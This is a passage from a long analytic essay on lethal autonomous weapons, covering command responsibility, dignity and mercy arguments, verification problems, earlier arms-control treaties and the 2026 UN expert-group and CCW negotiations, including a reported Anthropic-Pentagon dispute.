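Command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly. It makes superiors liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, but a drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. The doctrine would cover a general who knowingly let his officers keep using drones unlawfully, but not one whose drone once mistakenly attacked a bus. Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) instead uses the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses legal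 scholar Neha Jain's survey of other ways to fill the gap.

### Many small faults

Responsibility is hardest to assign when several people each did something slightly wrong. Suppose a mission would have had a one in 5,000 chance of destroying a bus if everyone had handled it properly. But an engineer used too few pictures taken at dusk, a tester skipped a session, a staff officer relied on an outdated school timetable, and the commander extended the attack by twenty minutes. If each lapse doubled the risk, together they raised it to about one in 300. The lapses account for more than nine-tenths of that risk, but no one was reckless, and a criminal court might acquit all four people.

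The army as an institution is still at fault here, because it was supposed to catch such lapses. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), the philosopher Seumas Miller treats responsibility for these weapons as partly collective and institutional. But he would prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop, and allow some supervised ones under strict conditions. An institution can pay compensation and change its procedures, but it can't go to prison, and the victims' families may feel that nobody has answered for the deaths.

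It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible when ordinary bombing kills the wrong people. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing, and some of their communications failed. Their targeting system led them to an empty field, so they looked nearby for a building that matched the description of their target, and chose the hospital. The American military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. The Pentagon also punished nobody for the strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

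If a narrow weapon destroys a bus by mistake, the victims' families would therefore often be in about the same position as the families in Kunduz. Somebody is usually morally responsible for part of what happened, but courts can't convict without a guilty mind, and armies seldom punish their own people severely for mistakes. Autonomy probably makes this worse by moving the last human decision further from the deaths. Investigators could ask the gunship's crew why they chose that building, but the drone may leave only a record that the bus scored above the threshold, which shows how the error happened but not who should have prevented it.

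### The supervisor as scapegoat

An army under pressure to find a culprit may blame the person who was watching the screen. After the second Patriot shooting, the board similarly wanted to reprimand an officer, although other people had designed the controls and trained the crews. Sparrow raised a related problem in 2007. If a fighter pilot decides whether to shoot by looking at icons that a computer has labelled friend or foe, it still matters who is responsible for the labels.

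Blaming the operator is convenient because an army can replace a junior officer in a week, whereas blaming the maker might halt a weapons programme and blaming a general would embarrass the government. A rule that somebody must answer for every strike could therefore encourage armies to keep a supervisor mainly to take the blame. It could also give supervisors another reason to approve whatever the software proposes, since they would have no excuse if they overruled it and were wrong.

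Investigators could test whether it is fair to blame the operator by showing the same display to twenty trained operators who don't know what happened to the bus, with the same workload and the same few seconds to decide. If eighteen of them approve the strike, most of the blame belongs to the people who designed the display, set the workload and approved the weapon. If only two do, the operator was probably careless.

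## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine select whom to kill?

Many people would object to letting a drone choose whom to kill even if it hit the wrong people less often than soldiers did and an officer answered for every death it caused. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns (2017), a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, asks whether machines should pick targets even if they can do it properly. The question applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. A soldier killed by a missile dies in the same way whether a pilot or a program picked him out, so anyone who objects has to explain why selection by a program wrongs him when selection by a pilot doesn't.

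### Has anybody weighed this death?

Heyns and the philosopher Peter Asaro argue roughly as follows:

1. A person may take a life only after considering whether this is justified in the case at hand.
2. A machine can't consider that, because it doesn't understand what a life is worth.
3. The people who built and launched the machine considered only a type of case, in advance.
4. Nobody therefore considered this death, so it is arbitrary even if the target was lawful.

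Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that a commander may delegate the authority to kill to another responsible person, whom the commander must then supervise, but not to an automated process. Asaro wants a treaty that requires a human to make an informed decision about the lives at stake in every use of force.

Heyns compares the drone to a law that makes the death penalty mandatory. Such a law fixes the sentence for everyone who meets certain criteria, and human rights bodies object to it because no judge can consider the particular prisoner. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because the law violated the dignity of the people on board.

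Heyns uses "dignity" to mean that each person is irreplaceable and that nobody may treat them as a mere object. Some governments in the CCW have taken up this argument, according to *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog. Heyns thinks the side using the drone loses dignity too, because people act as moral agents only if they make such choices themselves.

The comparison with courts is weaker than it looks, because a judge has a prisoner in custody and weeks to think, while soldiers, as Heyns accepts, are responding to an emergency. Soldiers also rarely weigh individual lives. The law generally lets them attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, and a machine-gunner who fires at a line of trees hasn't asked whether each man behind it needs to die. If step 1 requires weighing each life, it implies that most killing in war is wrong.

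Heyns asks for less than Asaro. He wants a person to deliberate at some point in the process, but not necessarily before every shot. He might accept a weapon that enters a building to kill one commander whom a person has identified, if it strikes soon after launch. He can even imagine people who only programmed a weapon keeping enough control, as long as they have a real chance to override it. The officer who sends drones after tanks for forty minutes could therefore satisfy Heyns, but not Asaro, if he can still call them off.

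### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser grant that a machine might one day make moral decisions as well as people do, but they argue that using such a machine in war would still be wrong because it could not act for the right reasons. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to them, explains their argument.

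Purves and his colleagues support this with two imaginary soldiers. One is a sociopath who doesn't care about anybody's life. The other is a racist who follows the laws of war but kills out of hatred. An army can't always keep such men out, but it would be disturbing if it recruited them as a matter of policy. They think deploying machines is similar, because a machine can't be moved by the value of a life either. They treat this as a strong reason against the weapons, but one that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh.

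*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers fall short of the ideal too. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is better than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones.

The examples also have a problem. The two soldiers are frightening partly because one would expect them to commit crimes as soon as nobody was watching, and assuming that the machine is reliable removes that fear. That leaves the insult of being killed by someone who hates you or doesn't care. But a drone, like a bullet, has no motive, so the argument works only if the drone is enough of an agent to need reasons of its own. Purves and his colleagues have in mind weapons with a narrow task but more sophisticated decision-making than the weapons in use when they wrote, whereas a drone that matches shapes seems closer to a bullet.

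### Mercy

A person who may lawfully kill can still decide not to. In December 1943, the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns uses the case to argue that when people carry out an attack, the law must permit it and a person must also think it warranted. An autonomous weapon removes the second requirement. In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns warned against replacing soldiers with machines that meet the minimum standard but can never rise above it.

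Engineers could program a drone to hold its fire when it detects raised hands or a stretcher. That would save some people, but the drone would be following a rule the engineers wrote in advance, and Stigler's case is striking because no rule required what he did.

Drone operators can show mercy even from a distance. The Wall Street Journal reported that in May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. A drone that selected its own targets would have needed software that understood his gestures to spare him.

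How much this matters depends on how often soldiers spare people, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose soldiers spare a share $m$ of the $N$ people they could lawfully kill, and wrongly kill $E_s$ civilians. Machines spare nobody and wrongly kill $E_m$ civilians. The total number of deaths is the same when

$$mN = E_s - E_m$$

If soldiers facing 1,000 lawful targets would kill 50 civilians and machines would kill 20, total deaths are equal when soldiers spare 3 per cent of the targets and machines spare none. If soldiers spare more, they kill fewer people than machines would, but more of the dead are civilians. Some of the combatants they spare will also return to war and kill others. The loss of mercy therefore matters, but it doesn't settle which force is better.

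### A mine, a shell and an indifferent soldier

If these arguments are sound, they should rule out autonomous weapons without ruling out weapons that nearly everyone accepts. The table shows how the arguments apply to the soldier on the road.

| What kills him | Did a person weigh his death? | Whose reasons lay behind it? | Could mercy have saved him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mine laid weeks earlier | No | Those of whoever laid it | No |
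| A shell fired at a map reference | Only as one of whoever was there | The commander's | Hardly; the gunners never saw him |
| A cruise missile | Only as one of whoever was there | The commander's | Hardly, after launch |
| A soldier who doesn't care | Barely | His own, such as they are | Yes, but it is unlikely |
| A self-targeting drone | Only as one of whoever matched the profile | The commander's | Not once it has lost its link |

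Heyns would accept that his argument condemns landmines. He wrote in his UN report that states banned them partly because no human decides whom they kill. But landmines would be objectionable anyway because they can't tell a soldier from a child, so the ban only weakly supports his argument.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, considers the idea that even in war a killer must relate to his victim as one person to another. This seems to rule out autonomous weapons, but existing weapons make the idea harder to defend. An officer who fires a shell or cruise missile at distant coordinates usually doesn't know whom she will kill, and nobody can know whom a mine will kill, because the victim is whoever happens to step on it. Sparrow concludes that neither kind of ignorance rules out a relationship of respect, unless we are prepared to reject those weapons as well. He adds that the comparison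 might make people more uneasy about mines and long-range missiles.

Another difficulty is that an indifferent soldier gives his victim no more thought than a machine would. Asaro accepts that having a human in the process isn't enough, and that someone who approves targets without time or information may be "no better than an automaton". Heyns replies that some people lack a sense of what life is worth, but machines can never have one. That is a good reason to choose better soldiers, but it doesn't explain why the indifferent soldier's victim is wronged less than the drone's.

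*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that supporters of a ban need a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity, and that they haven't agreed on one. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that these weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but aren't unique in this, and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

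### Sorting people by type

If letting a machine select whom to kill is wrong in itself, the most promising explanation is that some of these weapons sort people. A drone with a target profile for people compares each person with a description and attacks those who fit, whereas a shell kills whoever is where it lands. Human Rights Watch objects that such machines would kill without being able to understand or respect the value of a life, and campaigners often say that the machines reduce people to data.

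Unlike shells, these drones sort people, but that isn't obviously worse. A drone that attacks a soldier but not the farmer beside him is better for the farmer than a shell that kills both. The laws of war also sort people by type, since they let armies attack soldiers for belonging to the enemy's armed forces rather than for anything a particular soldier has done.

The objection is much stronger when the description replaces a judgement that somebody ought to make about the individual. A profile of "men of fighting age" treats a person's sex and age as sufficient grounds for killing him, whereas a profile of soldiers in enemy uniform at the front relies on a sign they wear partly so that others can identify them. Sorting people by profile therefore seems seriously wrong in itself when the profile is a guess about civilians, but not clearly wrong between two uniformed armies.

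Limiting these weapons to vehicles doesn't fully solve the problem. A tank usually has a crew of three or four people, and nobody weighs their lives when a drone recognises the tank's shape. Anyone who believes that every death needs its own human decision should object to this too. Heyns limits his argument to force against people, but that includes a drone strike on an occupied tank.

### Does the drone decide anything?

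In a narrow weapon such as the tank-hunting drones, people make most of the choices before launch, and the software only compares a score with a threshold. It doesn't consider sparing the soldier on the road. The phrase "letting a machine decide who dies" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that somebody has handed the machine a choice. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) similarly argues that autonomous weapons can't be full ethical agents because of the limits of their code.

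So it would be more accurate to say the officer decides that anyone in that area who fits the description may die, and nobody decides that this particular man should. Who dies depends on who walks down the road. This is close to what an artillery officer decides, and it is why Sparrow thinks at least some of these weapons carry out the intentions of the people who use them.

This also weakens an argument about soldiers that Skerker, Purves and Jenkins make in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They suggest that soldiers accept that other human combatants may attack them, but give no such permission to artificial agents, so a commander who deploys one breaks an unwritten contract. If a narrow weapon isn't an agent, the commander who deploys it is using the soldiers' permission himself, as he would if he fired a missile.

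How much the officer has decided depends on how specific his order was. "Any tank in this valley in the next forty minutes" leaves little open, but "any armed man in this province until the end of the month" leaves so much open that it is hard to say he has made a decision about anybody. Heyns calls a system automatic if it responds predictably and autonomous if it sometimes doesn't, and he is worried about the unpredictable ones. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus also concludes that these weapons are a problem at present because they are unpredictable. Unpredictability is a good reason to restrict them, but it doesn't make selection by machine wrong in itself, because it is a matter of degree and can be reduced by better testing or a smaller search area.

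### What refusing them would cost

If the machine makes fewer mistakes, as Arkin expects, refusing to use it means some civilians will die who could have lived. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that any case for a ban has to outweigh strong moral reasons of this kind.

In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) doubts that dignity can settle this question. He calls it an "integrative and open concept", which makes it easy to invoke and hard to apply. People under attack may also care far more about whether they survive than about how they were selected. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly without medical care, and asks whether a weapon that killed at once might be more dignified.

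Heyns accepts that a ban might lead to more deaths. He argues that we forbid torture even when it could save lives, and limit mass surveillance even when it could stop terrorists, because we want to protect a life worth living as well as survival. But the ban on torture protects the prisoner from being tortured, while a ban on the drone may not save the soldier on the road, because a pilot can kill him instead. The ban would also leave civilians in more danger where the drone would have been safer for them, and it is difficult to tell them that it protects their dignity.

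Sparrow has a better reply. He discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. He thinks such a preference hardly justifies the strikes, because people who bear no blame for a war are choosing between two threats to their lives. That is right, so an army can't use their preference to excuse an attack it shouldn't make. But if the attack will happen anyway, their preference is still a good reason to choose the safer weapon.

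A ban may also lead to fewer additional deaths than it first appears, because, as Asaro points out, software good enough to replace a person could advise one instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that over 10,000 attacks soldiers alone would wrongly kill 500 civilians, the machine alone would kill 300, and soldiers advised by the software would kill 320. Requiring a human decision would then result in 20 more deaths than using the machine alone, instead of 200 more if the soldiers had no software to advise them. Where jamming cuts the link between the soldiers and the weapon, they can't work together in this way, and the difference could be closer to 200 deaths unless the army calls off the attacks.

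*Crimes of Dispassion* objects that favourable comparisons often idealise the weapons. It argues that autonomous killing dehumanises both the victims and the people who use the weapons, because official authorisation and routine weaken moral limits. This worry is important, but it concerns consequences, and evidence could in principle show it to be mistaken.

### What the public, the Red Cross and the Vatican think

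Public attitudes matter to Sparrow's argument for a ban because he thinks convention partly determines what counts as respect. Mutilating a dead enemy doesn't hurt him, but it is wrong because people understand it as contempt for his humanity. If most people see killing by robot in the same way, an officer who sends one expresses contempt, whatever she privately feels. This argument can condemn robots without also condemning shells and cruise missiles, because a convention can exist even if people have no consistent theory behind it. But it also makes the wrong depend on public opinion, and Sparrow admits that this leaves the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

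Polls mostly support him. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries in December 2020, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned, about three in five people opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and about one in five supported it. Around two-thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found in survey experiments published in 2016 that Americans became much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American forces, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so. A convention that weakens when one's own soldiers are in danger is much less firm than the one against mutilating the dead. Both studies predate most of the reported use in Ukraine, which may have changed people's minds in either direction.

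The ICRC's case for banning autonomous weapons that target people is partly ethical. The ICRC holds that the process leading to a death matters as well as the result, and that people must keep their part in it. The Holy See takes a similar view. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV criticised political and military leaders for increasingly leaving decisions about life and death to machines.

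The ICRC's rule would still permit some attacks on tanks with people inside. This is hard to defend in principle, since the crew die without anyone having considered them. The rule makes more sense as a practical measure, because it forbids the weapons most likely to kill people based on a guess and barely restricts armies where machines are best at recognising their targets.

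## Can they be limited as mines, chemical and nuclear weapons have been?

The ICRC's rule would protect people only if states obeyed it, and each state would want to know whether its rivals were obeying it. This is harder to check for drones than for missiles or nerve gas, because the same drone can be piloted or autonomous depending on its software. Some limits partly avoid this problem, and some earlier bans have lasted without inspectors.

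### What inspectors can check

Inspectors check limits on nuclear weapons by tracking things that are large, rare or radioactive. Under New START, a treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could inspect each other's bases and count missiles, bombers and deployed warheads. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of plutonium and enriched uranium in states without nuclear weapons, and treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Making chemical weapons in large amounts requires factories, which inspectors can visit.

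| Weapon | What inspectors can check | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Missiles, bombers, stocks of plutonium and uranium | Warheads in storage |
| Chemical | Declared stocks and factories, traces in soil and blood | Small hidden stocks |
| Biological | Laboratories, though the same equipment makes vaccines | Possibly a whole programme |
| Mines | Stocks, and their destruction | Home-made mines |
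| Autonomous drones | Airframes, explosives, computers | Whether software or a pilot will choose the target |

The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the UN expert group, gives the example of a missile that can either hunt for tanks by itself or attack one an operator has chosen. An inspector could take the missile apart without learning which way its owner meant to use it.

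Inspectors could check a sample of drones for forbidden software. If one drone in a hundred carried it, examining 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding it. But an army with a day's notice could install a harmless version on every drone and put the forbidden one back after the inspectors left. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes much longer and is done in plants that inspectors can watch.

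States are also reluctant to share their code. Before the expert group adopted its report in September 2026, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Examining the wreckage after an attack rarely settles the question either.

### Limits that depend less on the software

The ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons "designed or used" to target humans directly. A target profile for people in a captured drone, or a brochure advertising such a profile, would be some evidence of a violation. But an army could reply that the software only guides the drone in its final approach, after a pilot has picked the person. It could also program the drone to target rifles or motorcycles, which would kill much the same people without a target profile for people.

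Limits on time can be partly physical, because a drone with a forty-minute battery can't search for a day, and anyone can measure how long a battery lasts. But an army could search the same area for 24 hours by launching 36 such drones one after another. Similarly, a thousand drones, each limited to a separate area of 25 square kilometres, would together search an area about the size of Sicily. In December 2025, a draft by the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group, addressed this by proposing limits on the scale of the whole operation, including its duration, its area and the number of attacks. However, the boundary of the area usually exists only in software, and a drone that has lost satellite navigation may cross it without detecting this.

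If armies logged every drone flight, inspectors would not need to examine every drone in advance. Each record would show who launched the drone, what limits they set and whether anyone approved the target. An army could keep the records secret and give an outside body only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. After a suspicious attack, the army would have to produce the record that matches the fingerprint. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme of this kind in 2013.

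Fingerprints make it hard to rewrite a record later, but they don't show that the original was true. An army could enter approvals that nobody gave, or leave out flights. Outsiders could compare the records with purchases. If an army had bought 10,000 drones and could account for only 6,000 in its records and warehouses, it would have to explain the other 4,000. In a war it could say that many had crashed or that the enemy had destroyed them, and this would often be true.

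### Why some bans lasted

A simple inequality helps to explain the record of earlier treaties. Suppose breaking a rule gives a state an advantage worth $g$, others catch it with probability $q$, and being caught costs it $L$, perhaps because suppliers leave or the enemy drops its own restraint. Breaking the rule pays only if

$$g > qL$$

For blinding lasers, $g$ was small. In 1995, CCW members banned lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, before armies had come to rely on them. Armies could keep the lasers they valued more, such as rangefinders, and the ban has largely held without inspections. A ban on autonomous weapons that also depended on what a weapon was designed for would be easy to escape, because a maker could say that it had designed the drone for a pilot.

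The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 raised $q$. Its members declare their stocks and relevant factories, which inspectors then visit. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 but kept some of its capability, and investigators later blamed its forces for sarin attacks in 2017. Inspections made large-scale cheating harder but did not stop a government that was willing to accept the consequences of being caught.

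The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Biological weapons are probably the closest parallel to autonomous weapons, since both rely on technology with ordinary uses and violations leave little that outsiders can count. But germs can spread back to the attacker's own people, which gives states another reason to avoid them that doesn't apply to drones with forbidden software.

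The mine ban shows what can happen when $g$ rises. After a CCW conference failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they signed a treaty in 1997. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) attributes these withdrawals to Russian threats, and Swissinfo counts them among the recent setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension and doesn't let a state at war leave until the war ends.

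These countries accepted the ban when they saw little need for mines, and changed their minds when they feared an invasion. The military value of autonomous drones is already clear to the two armies with the most experience of them. If an army secretly lets software choose which tanks to attack in a forest where radio signals are jammed, the chance of exposure might be 1 per cent, so $L$ would have to be more than 100 times the advantage to deter it. If it sends swarms to hunt people in a town, there will be survivors, videos and unexploded drones. If the chance of exposure is then 50 per cent, $L$ would only have to be more than twice the advantage. A rule against hunting people therefore looks easier to maintain than a rule against all autonomous attacks.

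### What the expert group agreed

The expert group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch dates the end of the meeting to the early hours of the 5th, and the Chair had suggested that delegates "stop the clock". The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains:

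- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon;
- a statement that international humanitarian law applies, with prohibitions and restrictions based on it;
- a requirement for human control and judgement, with some explanation of how people exercise them;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life;
- provisions on responsibility and accountability.

The December draft had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the "appropriate levels" of judgement in the Pentagon's directive, this lets the amount of control vary with the weapon and the place. In practice, a responsible chain of command would run the weapons, somebody would be able to deactivate them in time or they would disable themselves, and the software could not significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement. The draft also banned weapons whose effects nobody could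 anticipate and limit as the law requires.

Delegates describing the adopted version speak of "control and human judgment". Italy said people could exercise these directly or indirectly, and Türkiye said they do not require constant direct control. A commander who sets an area and a time limit before launch could therefore plausibly claim to comply. The standard is weaker than the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want, though how much weaker depends on how states apply it.

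Negotiators dropped several safeguards near the end of the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch adds that the final text no longer mentions ethics or the design and development of the weapons. The references to predictability and traceability are also gone. According to Reaching Critical Will, Russia had wanted to delete them since at least 2024, arguing that they were not legal categories. The loss of traceability matters for verification because logs are one of the few ways to check how an army used a weapon.

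France listed other points that needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and the practical side of accountability. The report is not binding, but it gave states an agreed text to negotiate from.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's five-yearly review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Decisions need consensus among all the parties, which lets a single great power block them, as Creutz (2026) had pointed out in May in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

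Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. It began as a binding protocol, but by Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Around 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

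Løvold, who edits a newsletter for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. But Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats quoted by The Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept.

The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument by consensus. It will also recommend the instrument's legal status, so a binding protocol remains possible, according to UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu, quoted by Anews. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) saw the extension mostly as a delay. Russia or the United States could block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

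### Who wants a treaty?

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. The United States asked for several more years of technical work and for voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. Israel also opposed quick binding rules, according to the Greek outlet Infocom.

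According to LB.ua, Ukraine was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol. Ukrainian forces were testing self-targeting weapons that year, but the two may be compatible, because a protocol could take years to come into force, and one modelled on the ICRC's proposals would still let Ukraine attack tanks and radars with such weapons.

China also expressed support or openness in November. This may commit it to little, because it has previously proposed banning only weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to stop after launch. Some European states' positions are less clear. France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, but Antena 3's account lists France, Germany and Britain among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have been willing to negotiate without committing to a binding result.

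The ICRC wanted an immediate mandate for binding rules and called the conference a missed opportunity. It pointed to an October vote in which 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution can't oblige anyone to negotiate. At least 35 of the 163 states must be outside the CCW, since it has only 128 parties.

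Most governments want some kind of rule, but fewer than 163 firmly support a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules in August. By September, 76 had said they were ready to move to negotiations, and 70 of those were CCW parties.

### The case against new rules

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough because it already forbids attacks on civilians, whoever or whatever selects the target. Human Rights Watch (2021) replied that a treaty would clarify and strengthen that law, and in den Bosch told Reuters that some states see gaps in accountability because the law places duties on people, not machines.

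The reply is persuasive on details that existing law leaves open. The law doesn't specify how long a drone may search, or whether an operator with a working radio link must look at each target before the drone attacks. Two armies could answer these questions differently in good faith. But a treaty that only repeated the duty to obey existing law wouldn't settle them either, and much of the September report does little more than repeat that duty.

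Others fear that rivals will cheat. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept it. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes him after the United States and China had declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI.

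A state that gave up autonomous drones for hunting tanks where radio signals are jammed could lose battles to an enemy that kept them. It is much less clear that an army needs autonomous drones that pick out people in a town, even if its enemy has them, because it could still use piloted drones there. If a state loses little by following a rule, it can keep following it even when others cheat.

Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war because they are precise. That may be true of attacks on warships or radars, but no army has published field data showing this for attacks on people. The argument also applies mainly to a total ban, while the ICRC and the main campaign groups want to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. A regulation such as a forty-minute limit would not make a drone less precise.

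Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November that states could agree on a treaty in 15 months, and rejected an American suggestion to spend five years on the mandate. The speed of the mine ban negotiations supports her estimate, but they moved quickly partly because the states that opposed the ban had no veto.

### American policy in 2026

CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in January 2026 on speeding up military AI. In the memo, Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts with AI suppliers. The White House later ordered a review of Directive 3000.09 that may loosen the Pentagon's rules, though they never required a person to approve every target.

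The contract language led to a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence but said current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but insisted on access for all lawful purposes. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

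The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse, and that it can lose government business by refusing. The dispute has little direct effect on narrow weapons, because a drone can recognise tanks with a small program on a cheap computer and doesn't need a general-purpose model like Claude. An army that loses one supplier of such programs can find another or write its own.

The United States has not ruled out every kind of agreement. Its delegation said in Geneva that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week. A bilateral understanding would avoid the veto that each member country has in the CCW, but checking the software would still be a problem.

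### A treaty without the opponents

Supporters of binding rules have two ways around the consensus rule. One is Article 8 of the CCW. As Stop Killer Robots explains, if at least 65 parties agree to a written proposal for a new protocol, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it, open to all states. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough. However, under Article 8 the conference must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention. States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so an opponent could claim a veto again at the end.

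The other option is a separate treaty, like those on mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. After an earlier CCW conference failed in 2021, Amnesty International UK compared the deadlock to the conditions that had produced those two treaties. Not every supporter of binding rules wants to leave the CCW. South Africa warned in September that competing forums could deepen the divisions, and Russia called any other forum counterproductive.

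A separate treaty would probably leave out Russia, the United States and Israel. It could still stop its members from making or selling autonomous weapons that target people, and make armies elsewhere more reluctant to admit using them. It would do less to restrict components, since the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia carried American minicomputers despite American export controls. Ukraine's membership would matter more than most, because few other supporters have as much experience of using such weapons or would lose as much by giving some of them up.
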